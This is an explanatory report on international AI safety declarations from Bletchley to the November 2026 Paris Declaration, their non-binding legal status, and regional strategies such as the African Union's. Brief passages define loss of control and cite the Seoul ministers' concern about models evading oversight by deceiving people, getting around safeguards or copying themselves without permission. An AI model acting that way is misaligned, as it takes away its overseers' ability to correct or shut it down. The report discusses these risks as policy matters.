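# How countries join international AI safety declarations and how regional strategies shape national AI policy

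## International AI declarations and regional AI strategies: the basics

On 9 November 2026, Sierra Leone signed a declaration on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United Kingdom, Japan, France, five other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed it, according to the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

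Since 2023, governments have endorsed several international texts on advanced AI, most of them at summits in Bletchley Park, England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credit the summits with the first international declaration on advanced AI safety and argue that no other forum deals specifically with the most capable systems. Over the same period, regional organisations such as the African Union have written AI strategies for their members, and many of those members have also written national plans.

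Sierra Leone is an unexpected signatory. No frontier AI developer is based there, and it is not among the 13 African states that *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) counted as having a national AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. What has its government promised by signing? Sierra Leone also belongs to the African Union, which adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. How does a regional strategy like this shape a country's own plans, budgets and laws, if at all? And what can a small state gain from, or change in, agreements about AI systems built in other countries?

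### Frontier AI and the risks in question

The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the first in the series, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as Computer Weekly reported at the time. The definition also includes specialised systems whose capabilities could cause harm, so a model that only designs proteins can fall under it. Velasco and colleagues prefer the term "advanced AI", which also covers general-purpose and specialised systems that match or exceed the most powerful systems of the day.

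Under both definitions, what counts as frontier AI changes over time, because neither names a model or sets a fixed amount of computing power. A system at the frontier in 2023 can be well behind it three years later, and a government that endorses a text on frontier AI is endorsing statements that will apply to models that do not exist yet.

The declarations address risks from misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately causes harm with the help of a model, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. An accident is unintended harm that results when a system fails or behaves in a way its makers did not foresee. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct it or shut it down.

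Official wording does not always separate accidents from loss of control. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by countries attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the phrase "misuse and issues of control", and the UK government press release on the summit called the control issues "unintended", which combines the two. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 explicitly mentions loss of control.

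Several governments have set up bodies to test advanced models and study these risks. These bodies are usually called AI safety institutes, even when their official names differ. Britain's has been named the AI Security Institute since 2025.

### Kinds of text

A declaration is a text in which governments state shared aims or promises without making a treaty. The Bletchley Declaration is the standard example. A government endorses a declaration by publicly putting its name to it, through a signature at a ceremony, a place on the host's list, or a notice weeks later. Endorsement is a political commitment, a promise between governments that carries political weight but does not bind them in international law.

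Companies and research groups sometimes sign declarations alongside states, as they did in Paris in 2026, which can make a declaration look like an agreement among equals. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this is misleading because, although many kinds of actors take part in AI diplomacy, states still set the agenda, negotiate and carry out what they agree.

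The United Nations General Assembly adopts resolutions by vote or by consensus, with one vote for each of its 193 members, and states do not sign them. In March 2024 it adopted a resolution on AI and sustainable development by consensus. That September it adopted the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital technology more broadly and includes a part on AI, as an annex to another resolution. Countries that have never been invited to a summit took part in both.

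A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding in international law. The main AI example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. A state that signs a treaty of this sort usually consents to be bound only when it later ratifies the treaty, a formal step that often needs a vote in parliament.

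Below the international level, regional organisations adopt strategies, which are plans or guides for their members. One example is the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024, which Okolo and Raji describe as non-binding guidance that could prepare the way for a binding instrument later. A document's title does not reliably show whether it is international or regional. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which came out of a 2025 summit on the continent, takes the form of a declaration but has regional membership.

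A national AI strategy is one government's published plan. Kenya, Egypt and Rwanda each have one. Such a plan usually creates no legal duties by itself, so a ministry that misses a target in it has not broken the law. National laws do create duties, as South Korea's AI Basic Act has since it came into force in January 2026. Countries often spend a long time drafting legislation between publishing a plan and passing a law. Okolo and Raji record that four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives on 3 December 2024, but bills at that stage of the parliamentary process are not yet binding.

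Two more terms describe the traffic between these levels. Domestication means turning an international or regional text into national plans, institutions, budgets or law. Alignment means agreement in content between a national plan and a regional strategy, whether or not one caused the other. The second half of that definition matters, since two documents can both call for better data protection because both drew on the same European model, or simply because it is an obvious thing to ask for. (AI researchers use "alignment" for something else, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend.)

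### Regional organisations and who acts for them

A regional organisation is a body that states in one part of the world set up, normally by treaty, to act together. These organisations vary greatly in how much they can do without further approval from their members and in who speaks for them.

The African Union has 55 members. Its highest body is the Assembly of heads of state and government. The Executive Council, which ranks below the Assembly and is made up mostly of foreign ministers, endorsed the continental AI strategy at a meeting in Ghana. The African Union Commission, the permanent secretariat in Addis Ababa, prepares texts and represents the Union abroad. When the Commission endorses an international declaration, this does not count as an endorsement by the 55 member governments. The Union also works with subregional blocs called regional economic communities, such as ECOWAS in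 West Africa. Sierra Leone belongs to both ECOWAS and the Union.

Unlike other regional organisations, the European Union, which has 27 members, can make law. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopt it. The EU AI Act of 2024 went through this process and applies in every member state. Natorski describes it as the first legally binding international regulation of AI, and its binding force distinguishes it from a regional strategy. In diplomacy, the EU acts under its own name alongside some of its members. At Seoul in 2024, for instance, it endorsed the ministers' statement together with France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, while its other members did not sign individually.

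ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, has had 11 members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its leaders and ministers decide by consensus, and its secretariat in Jakarta supports them but cannot legislate. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024. ASEAN members tend to endorse AI summit statements individually. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, but ASEAN itself did not.

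### The main texts, 2023 to November 2026

Three of the texts below have similar names. The Paris Statement dates from the February 2025 summit. The Paris Declaration is the November 2026 text that Sierra Leone signed. Its French host published it under a different title, as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). "The Call" on its own refers to the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Norway and Finland launched in September 2026.

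| Date | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| February 2024 | ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | ASEAN's 10 members at the time | Not a member | Not a member |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI and sustainable development | 193 UN members, by consensus | Yes | Yes |
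| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| July 2024 | African Union Continental AI Strategy | 55 members, through the Executive Council | Not a member | Not a member |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention (treaty) | 9 states and the EU on the opening day | Yes (signature) | No |
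| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | 193 UN members, by consensus | Yes | Yes |
| February 2025 | Paris Statement | 58 to 61 countries, plus organisations | No | Yes |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | About 90 countries and organisations together | Yes | Yes |
| September 2026 | The Call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; 21 countries a day later | No | No |
| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | 9 countries, as of 10 November | No | No |

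All 28 governments at the Bletchley summit signed its declaration. Computer Weekly and FOX 35 Orlando's *Multi-nation agreement seeks cooperation on development of 'frontier' AI tech* (2023) both give that count, and the FOX 35 article includes the United States and China among the signatories. The Seoul summit produced two texts, which people often conflate. A small group of leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. The ministers' text has a longer list of countries, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* names all 27, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

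The number of signatories is least certain for the Paris Statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries had signed, as had the EU and the African Union Commission. Three days after the summit, TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) put the number at 61. Late signatures probably explain most of the gap, since Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée had said more countries might still join. The two outlets may also have counted organisations differently.

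*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories and 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), describes the signatories as 22 leaders from 20 countries, which is correct only if von der Leyen is counted as a leader without a country. The Call remained open to other leaders after its launch, and by the next day the total stood at 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

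The published list of governments that signed the Paris call changed within a day. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists six governments and includes a note that the text was open to new endorsements. The following morning, the Dutch government published a list of nine, which added Sierra Leone, Japan and the United Kingdom, and gave 9 November as the signing date for all of them. Either the three joined within hours, or 9 November is the date of the declaration rather than of each signature. The Japanese company Sakana AI is also on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The word "verification" appears in the French and Dutch copies, in a sentence on what the signatories agree is urgent, but not in the Canadian copy.

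The United States and China have each skipped texts that the other joined, and neither is on the two lists from autumn 2026. Countries can also attend a meeting without signing its text. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the November meeting but the United States did not sign. The drop from 28 countries at Bletchley to nine in Paris does not show that support fell, because the Bletchley figure comes from a two-day summit whose host had invited every signatory, while the Paris figure is a day-old count of a list that was still growing.

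## What endorsing a declaration means in law

A government that endorses an AI declaration almost never takes on a legal duty by doing so. International lawyers judge whether a declaration is binding by whether the governments intended it to be. AI declarations seldom state that intention directly, so lawyers infer it from the wording, the circumstances of the signing and what the signatories do afterwards.

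### Telling a treaty from a political commitment

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A text called a declaration can therefore be a treaty, and calling a text an "agreement" does not make it binding. The Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States, builds on this definition in its guidelines. Hollis (2020), who drafted the guidelines, counts political commitments as agreements alongside treaties and contracts in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*.

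In this scheme, an agreement must contain a promise about future behaviour. Listing shared views, which takes up much of any AI declaration, does not count as a promise. For example, the signatories of the Paris Declaration of November 2026 make no political or legal commitment when they observe that frontier models cross national borders.

The legal status of a promise depends on whether the participants intended to bind themselves legally. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, provisionally adopted this test in 2026 in five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements. Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* gives their wording and the debate behind them. In that debate, Charles Jalloh, the Commission's member from Sierra Leone, stressed that verbs, clauses and other signs are evidence of intention, not additional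 criteria. Some states and tribunals prefer what Hollis calls an objective test, which gives the text priority over what the signatories say they meant. The two tests usually give the same answer, but they can differ when a text reads like a treaty and its signatories deny that it is one.

Hollis lists features typical of each kind of text. The table compares the main ones with the Paris Declaration, using the version published by the Government of the Netherlands.

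| Feature | Typical of a treaty | Typical of a political commitment | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Treaty, convention, agreement, protocol | Declaration, understanding, arrangement | Declaration |
| Name for those who sign | Parties | Participants | "We", "policy makers", "developers" |
| Verbs | Shall, agree, must, undertake | Should, seek, promote, intend | Mostly "commit" and "recognize"; "agree" once |
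| Final clauses | Consent to be bound, entry into force, depositary, denunciation | Coming into effect, modifications | None |

The verbs are less clear-cut than the rest. The Paris Declaration does not use "shall", the ordinary treaty verb. "Commit" is on neither of Hollis's lists of verbs, although he associates the noun "commitments" with political texts. The Bletchley signatories of 2023 used "resolve", which states a purpose but not a duty. The Paris signatories, however, "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, and a lawyer arguing that the declaration binds them would probably start with the word "agree".

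One treaty verb would be weak evidence that a declaration is binding. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported for the Commission's drafting committee that no single element is sufficient and that lawyers should weigh all the elements together, case by case. A treaty verb has to be weighed against the missing final clauses, which come at the end of a treaty and set out how states join, when it takes effect and how they leave. Governments have little use for such clauses in a text they do not mean to be binding, so their presence or absence is strong evidence. In 2017 the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya was a treaty, partly because it provided for its own entry into force.

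Registration is a further sign, because a government that registers a text evidently thinks it is a treaty. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires UN members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, and a party cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body. But registering a text does not make it a treaty, and an unregistered treaty is still a treaty. Ratification is a more visible sign. A head of government can usually endorse a declaration without a vote, but the EU needed the European Parliament's consent to the Council of Europe's AI convention. Members gave it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

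Drafters could remove most of the doubt about whether a text is binding by adding one sentence. Hollis's sample wording includes a statement that the text creates no legally binding rights or obligations. The Commission's draft conclusions treat such a sentence as "normally sufficient" to settle the matter, though other provisions can contradict it. The Paris Declaration has no such sentence. Fife reported that some members of the Commission warned against reading anything into such an omission, so it does not make the declaration binding.

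The way governments published the text supports the same conclusion. The Élysée filed it as a press release, the Prime Minister of Canada listed it among official statements, and the Dutch government labelled it a diplomatic statement.

The legal effect of endorsing an AI declaration is fairly easy to determine, but the line between treaties and non-binding agreements is not always so clear. Santalova notes that it became an issue in an arbitration between Rwanda and the United Kingdom over their asylum partnership, and that the tribunal gave its award in 2026, while the Commission was still debating the subject.

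### Could a public promise bind a state anyway?

A more ambitious argument is that the endorsement binds the government even though the declaration is not a treaty. It rests on the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, in which Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and ministers announced an end to the tests in a communiqué, a diplomatic note, a letter, a press conference and a speech to the UN General Assembly. The Court held that these statements, taken together, legally bound France, although nobody had promised France anything in return. It therefore did not need to decide the original dispute.

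The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) turned the reasoning in these and later cases into general conditions. Applied to an AI declaration, the argument goes like this:

1. An endorsement is a public declaration by a state.
2. The person who makes it has the authority to bind the state.
3. The declaration shows a will to be legally bound.
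4. Its terms are clear and specific.
5. Other states may therefore rely on the promise, and the government may not revoke it arbitrarily.

The Guiding Principles cover unilateral acts, meaning declarations by one state. Endorsing an AI declaration is a public act, but it is less clearly a unilateral one, because the declaration is a joint text. If nine governments draft a text together and choose not to make it a treaty, it would be strange for their signatures to turn it into nine separate binding promises.

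Signatories usually have the authority to bind their states. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have it because of their office, and the Dutch list describes the government signatories in Paris as heads of state and government. The authority of the technology ministers who endorsed the ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024 is less clear, because other ministers can bind a state only within their own field and only if the state has authorised them to.

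The argument usually fails on the question of whether the state intended to be bound. In a 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the Court considered a public statement by Mali's president that his government would comply with the findings of a mediation commission. It found no legal undertaking, and observed that the two states could have bound themselves by an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to. The Paris signatories could have done so too. Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom had all signed an AI treaty before November 2026, so they were familiar with that option. Governments can also single out one binding promise in an otherwise political text, which the Paris Declaration does not do. The Yaoundé Code of Conduct, an African text that came up in the Commission's debate, is expressly non-binding except for one provision on mutual assistance.

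Most of the wording is also too vague to be binding. The Paris signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which leaves a court nothing to enforce. In 2006 the Court found a Rwandan minister's statement that the country would shortly withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties insufficiently specific, partly because it gave no timetable, and few AI promises are more definite. Where the scope of a promise is in doubt, the Guiding Principles call for a restrictive reading, with particular caution if the promise has no specific addressee.

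Hollis notes that legal authorities disagree about whether a unilateral promise binds a state because the state intended it to or because others reasonably relied on it. On the reliance view, a government could be bound by a promise it thought was only political if another state changed its position because of the promise and was left materially worse off. Suppose a small state closed its own model-testing programme because a larger one had agreed to publish its evaluations in a form others could use. The small state would probably have only the beginnings of a case, because it would still have to show that relying on a political text was reasonable.

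A government could make a legally binding promise about AI, but no AI declaration since 2023 is worded as one. For example, a prime minister could tell the UN General Assembly that no company in the country will train a model above a stated size before a stated date, and that the government regards this as a legal obligation.

### What a non-binding text can still do

Other governments will expect a signatory to keep its word. Hollis advises states to honour political commitments for that reason and to keep public registries of at least the significant ones. A registry would help a small foreign ministry, where the official who has to answer for an endorsement may not be the one who arranged it.

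A political text can also affect the law indirectly. Courts and governments may use it to interpret an earlier treaty, because even a non-binding agreement can be evidence of how the parties understand that treaty. An international organisation can copy the text's wording into a decision, negotiators into a treaty, and a parliament into a statute. Hollis points out that most of these routes require a new political decision. Members of the International Law Commission were warier about two other routes: estoppel, which stops a state from going back on a position that others have relied on, and a general duty of good faith.

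Declarations can also contribute to customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states behave consistently and regard that behaviour as legally required. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf for the United States. The claim could not bind other states, but other governments soon made similar claims, and states adopted the idea in a treaty in 1958. An AI norm could develop the same way if governments not only endorsed, say, independent testing of frontier models at summits but also began to require it and came to treat it as a legal duty.

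Once a government endorses a declaration, campaigners and opposition politicians at home can quote the endorsement. They then only have to persuade the government to act on a principle it has already accepted. How often this works has to be judged from the evidence on compliance.

### A signature without a whistleblower channel

In the Paris Declaration, policy makers commit to offer secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Employees and others with good reason to worry about "systemic risks" should be able to report them there without being punished in court or at work. Suppose a government signs but creates no channel. Two years later, an engineer at an AI developer in that country learns that the company has concealed a serious loss-of-control incident. With nowhere confidential to report it, the engineer tells a journalist and loses their job.

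If a government fails to do what it endorsed in a declaration, the other signatories have no legal claim. The government has broken no international obligation, so they cannot demand reparation or take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to a breach. The International Court of Justice could hear a case only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction, and the declaration has no complaints procedure of its own. Other governments can complain in private or in public, raise the failure at the next summit, share less information, or make technical help conditional on a working channel. They could already do all of this before the declaration was signed, but the signature makes their complaint harder to dismiss.

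A minister can also easily reply that the work is under way, because the promise has no deadline, names no responsible body and does not define "systemic risks".

The engineer would have to rely on national law in the country's own courts. According to Hollis, a political commitment has no direct effect there. If an existing statute protects disclosures "in the public interest" without mentioning AI, a judge in some countries might consult the declaration as evidence of government policy. In some common-law countries, a lawyer could argue that the public promise created a legitimate expectation, but the argument would be weak because the promise is so vague. In Finland, France or the Netherlands, the engineer might have rights under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which applies regardless of what the government signed in Paris.

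Under a treaty in force, other parties could hold the state responsible for failing to set up the channel. The engineer might still lose, since each country decides what effect treaties have in its domestic law, and many courts will not apply one until parliament has passed a statute.

Citizens can probably make the most use of a declaration. They can ask members of parliament to question the minister, request the documents officials prepared before the signing, or draft a bill using the declaration's wording. None of this helps the engineer, who would have been badly mistaken to rely on the declaration for protection.

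### Companies on the same list

Microsoft and eight other companies signed the Paris Declaration alongside Norway and the eight other governments. States and international organisations can be parties to a treaty, but a company ordinarily cannot, so the companies' signatures are one more sign that nobody thought they were concluding a treaty. Fife reported that the Commission's drafting committee deliberately left private entities out of its work on non-binding agreements as well, but Hollis's wider definition of a political commitment allows for "other actors".

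The declaration does not appear to be a contract either. To identify a contract, Hollis would look for a clause stating which country's law governs it, and the declaration has none.

Some of the promises clearly apply to one group. Governments are to provide the whistleblower channels, and developers are to build mechanisms for shutting their models down. Other promises are made by "we", which makes it hard to tell who must do what. The signatories jointly commit to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For Norway this could mean enforcing the standards, and for Mistral AI, a French developer, obeying them. The Norwegian government presumably did not mean to take responsibility for Mistral's conduct, but the sentence does not distinguish between their obligations.

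The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, Stanciuc reported. Enforcement against the companies would have to come from national law. A government can write the shutdown promise into a licence, a procurement contract or a statute. A company that falsely told customers or investors it could shut down its models might also break consumer-protection or securities law in some countries, whether or not it had signed in Paris.

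### Two AI treaties

Unlike the Paris Declaration, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on the use of AI, and counted 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026. It is not yet in force.

Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications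 must come from members. Even if all four had come the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

For now, the other signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, have only the limited duty that the Vienna Convention attaches to signature. Until a signatory ratifies or makes clear that it will not, it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. That is a modest duty, but it is a legal one, and signing the Paris Declaration creates nothing comparable. Any country in the world can join the convention. No African state had signed it by late October, and neither had Bahrain, so Bahrain and Sierra Leone are the two Paris signatories with no link to it. (Finland, France and the Netherlands had not signed individually but are members of the EU.)

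As is usual for a treaty, the convention deals with companies by placing duties on states. Each party must address the risks that private actors create but can choose how. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures", and the EU said it would rely mainly on its AI Act.

The agreement that founds the World AI Cooperation Organisation is a different sort of treaty. Representatives of 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as independent and intergovernmental, with its headquarters in Shanghai. The signatories included ten African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil, Serbia and others, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global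 AI co-operation body* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development.

Some treaties, as Hollis points out, bind states by creating an organisation rather than by regulating conduct, and the Shanghai agreement appears to be mainly of this kind. Members accept the organisation's existence and rules. Nothing in the announced aims and functions requires members to test frontier models or protect whistleblowers, so the binding agreement contains weaker AI safety commitments than the non-binding text signed in Paris.

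China's legislature has since ratified the agreement, and the number of founding members has grown to 38, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), an account of a Chinese foreign ministry briefing in November. President Xi Jinping had already announced in July that the organisation had come into being. The ministry's spokesperson said that China was "taking the lead" in ratifying, which suggests that most of the other founding members, like most signatories of the European convention, had signed a treaty but not yet consented to be bound by it.

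## What the declarations ask governments to do

The declarations are not legally binding, so their value depends largely on what governments promised and whether anyone can tell if they kept those promises. Some promises are specific enough to check, but many are so general that a government could hardly break them. Five questions help tell them apart: who must act, how strong the verb is, what the signatories promise to do, by when, and who checks.

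### The five questions applied to one sentence

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative made a promise about risk thresholds, the points at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without extra precautions. They planned to identify these thresholds, and to define the capabilities that could make a model so dangerous, with the "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. The Australian Government reproduces the full sentence, and the five questions give these answers:

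1. Who must act? The ministers, working with companies, civil society and academics. No country or ministry has the lead.
2. How strong is the verb? "Plan" is moderately strong, but "ambition" weakens it.
3. What do they promise to do? They will identify thresholds, define dangerous capabilities and develop proposals. A short paper that the next summit ignored would be enough.
4. By when? Before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, less than nine months later.
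5. Who checks? Nobody.

Even so, this is one of the most specific promises in any of the declarations, because it has both a product and a date.

The verbs in these declarations fall into a rough order of strength. Governments that "note", "recognise" or "welcome" something are commenting on it and need not act. With "encourage" and "call for", they ask someone, usually someone else, to act. "Aim", "intend" and "plan" describe what the signatories expect to do themselves, and "resolve", "commit" and "agree" are the strongest. But qualifying phrases can undo a strong verb. A government that promises to act "as appropriate" decides for itself whether the promise applies.

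### Bletchley and Seoul: frontier risk first

In the declaration published by the UK government, the signatories at Bletchley in November 2023 resolved to work together for safe AI through existing international forums, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and keep up a global dialogue. All four are promises to cooperate. A government can keep them by sending officials to meetings and scientists to workshops, and it would be hard to show that a government had broken one.

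The more practical content is in a two-part agenda. In the first part, the signatories would identify risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. In the second, each country would develop its own policies according to the level of risk. These policies would include more openness from developers, ways to measure and test models, and expertise within government. The signatories added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. They also used "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, once in their main promise on frontier risk, to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

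The governments asked less of companies. They wrote that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting harmful capabilities. The only future date in the text is 2024, when the governments hoped to meet again.

Development was already a minor theme at Bletchley. The signatories welcomed policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity, and mentioned the digital divide and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but the two-part agenda included none of this.

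From the first summit onwards, a minority of the governments that endorsed the main text discussed testing directly with the developers, separately from the rest. None of them was African. The summit chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended the summit but are not in this group. The same ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later.

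The Seoul leaders' declaration is short and mildly worded. In its most practical passage, the leaders support efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and "strive" to promote cooperation between them. An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, lists steps that the leaders "may" take, including sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and building tests and datasets together. The leaders also intend to "report progress", but they do not specify who would receive the reports or how often. This is the closest any of the summit texts comes to a check on governments.

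The ministers' statement, adopted the next day, has the fullest description of frontier risk in the summit series. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

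Their promises about these dangers are weaker than the description suggests. In the part on safety, the ministers mostly "recognize" and "acknowledge", although they also "plan" to share good practice and test datasets. The phrase "we are committed" appears four times in the statement, always under the headings of innovation and inclusivity, where the ministers promise measures such as AI education and wider access to AI resources for small firms and universities. The strongest promise about risk is in the closing part, where they "resolve" to advance further scientific reports on it. Perhaps the ministers were being realistic, since governments already knew how to run training programmes but nobody had yet agreed how to set a risk threshold.

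Only the first of two neighbouring sentences in the statement applies to countries without a frontier developer. In it, the ministers recognise their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their jurisdictions, including the risks from deployment and use. This applies to Rwanda once a Rwandan hospital or bank starts using such a model. In the second sentence, the ministers recognise a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of models "developed in our jurisdictions", which doesn't apply to Rwanda because no frontier models are developed there.

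### Paris and New Delhi: access and development

The Paris Statement of February 2025 does not include the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had planned to bring to Paris. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the version sent to EU member states three days before the summit opened, which still had "XX" in place of the number of countries taking part. In the published statement, reproduced in dig.watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), that number is "over 100", far more than the 58 to 61 countries that endorsed the statement.

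The statement has six priorities, and they show how far the subject had widened:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- keeping AI open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- helping innovation and avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"
- coordinating international governance

Safety is part of the statement's second priority and the subject of one later paragraph. In that paragraph, the participants praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. The word "frontier" does not appear in the statement.

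Many of the statement's sentences also describe what happened at or around the summit, so they contain no promise that a government could later break. Founding members "have launched" a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, meant to support projects with data, computing power, training and money. The participants "have discussed" AI and energy. The platform offers support that many poorer countries need, but it belongs to its founding members, and a government that merely endorsed the statement has no duty to pay for it.

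In their firmest commitment about the future, the participants reaffirmed that they would start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which UN members had agreed to five months earlier in the Global Digital Compact. They also acknowledged the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which none of the other declarations mentions, as one of the existing initiatives behind their priorities. The Union had adopted the strategy only seven months earlier, and the participants did not promise to carry out any part of it.

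The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the series held in the Global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The summit adopted a declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) with seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called "Chakras". The first six pillars each refer to one voluntary initiative or set of materials, and the last refers to two.

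| Pillar | Initiative or materials | What the endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources | Take note |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI | Take note |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice | Recognise |
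| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | Take note |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development | Take note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles on efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure | Recognise the principles, take note of the playbook |

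To "take note" of a charter is to acknowledge that it exists. An endorser does not have to join any of these initiatives, pay for them or use them. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the whole declaration as voluntary and non-binding. The declaration's strongest phrase is "we remain committed", which refers to advancing the endorsers' "shared aspirations".

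The New Delhi text does not contain the words "frontier", "safety" or "risk". In its pillar on secure and trusted AI, the endorsers recognise the importance of security, technical solutions, suitable policy frameworks and "industry-led voluntary measures". A government could use this heading to cover testing for loss of control, or only to cover protecting a hospital's computers from hackers.

Governments could do little to change the wording once they arrived in New Delhi, because any bargaining over the substance had apparently finished by then. The revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated eight days before the summit opened, differs from the final text only in small corrections and in the list of endorsers.

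Frontier risk became less prominent at each summit after Bletchley, where it took up both parts of the agenda. At Seoul it shared the programme with innovation and inclusivity. One of the six main paragraphs in the Paris Statement covered safety, and in New Delhi a pillar on security and trust replaced it.

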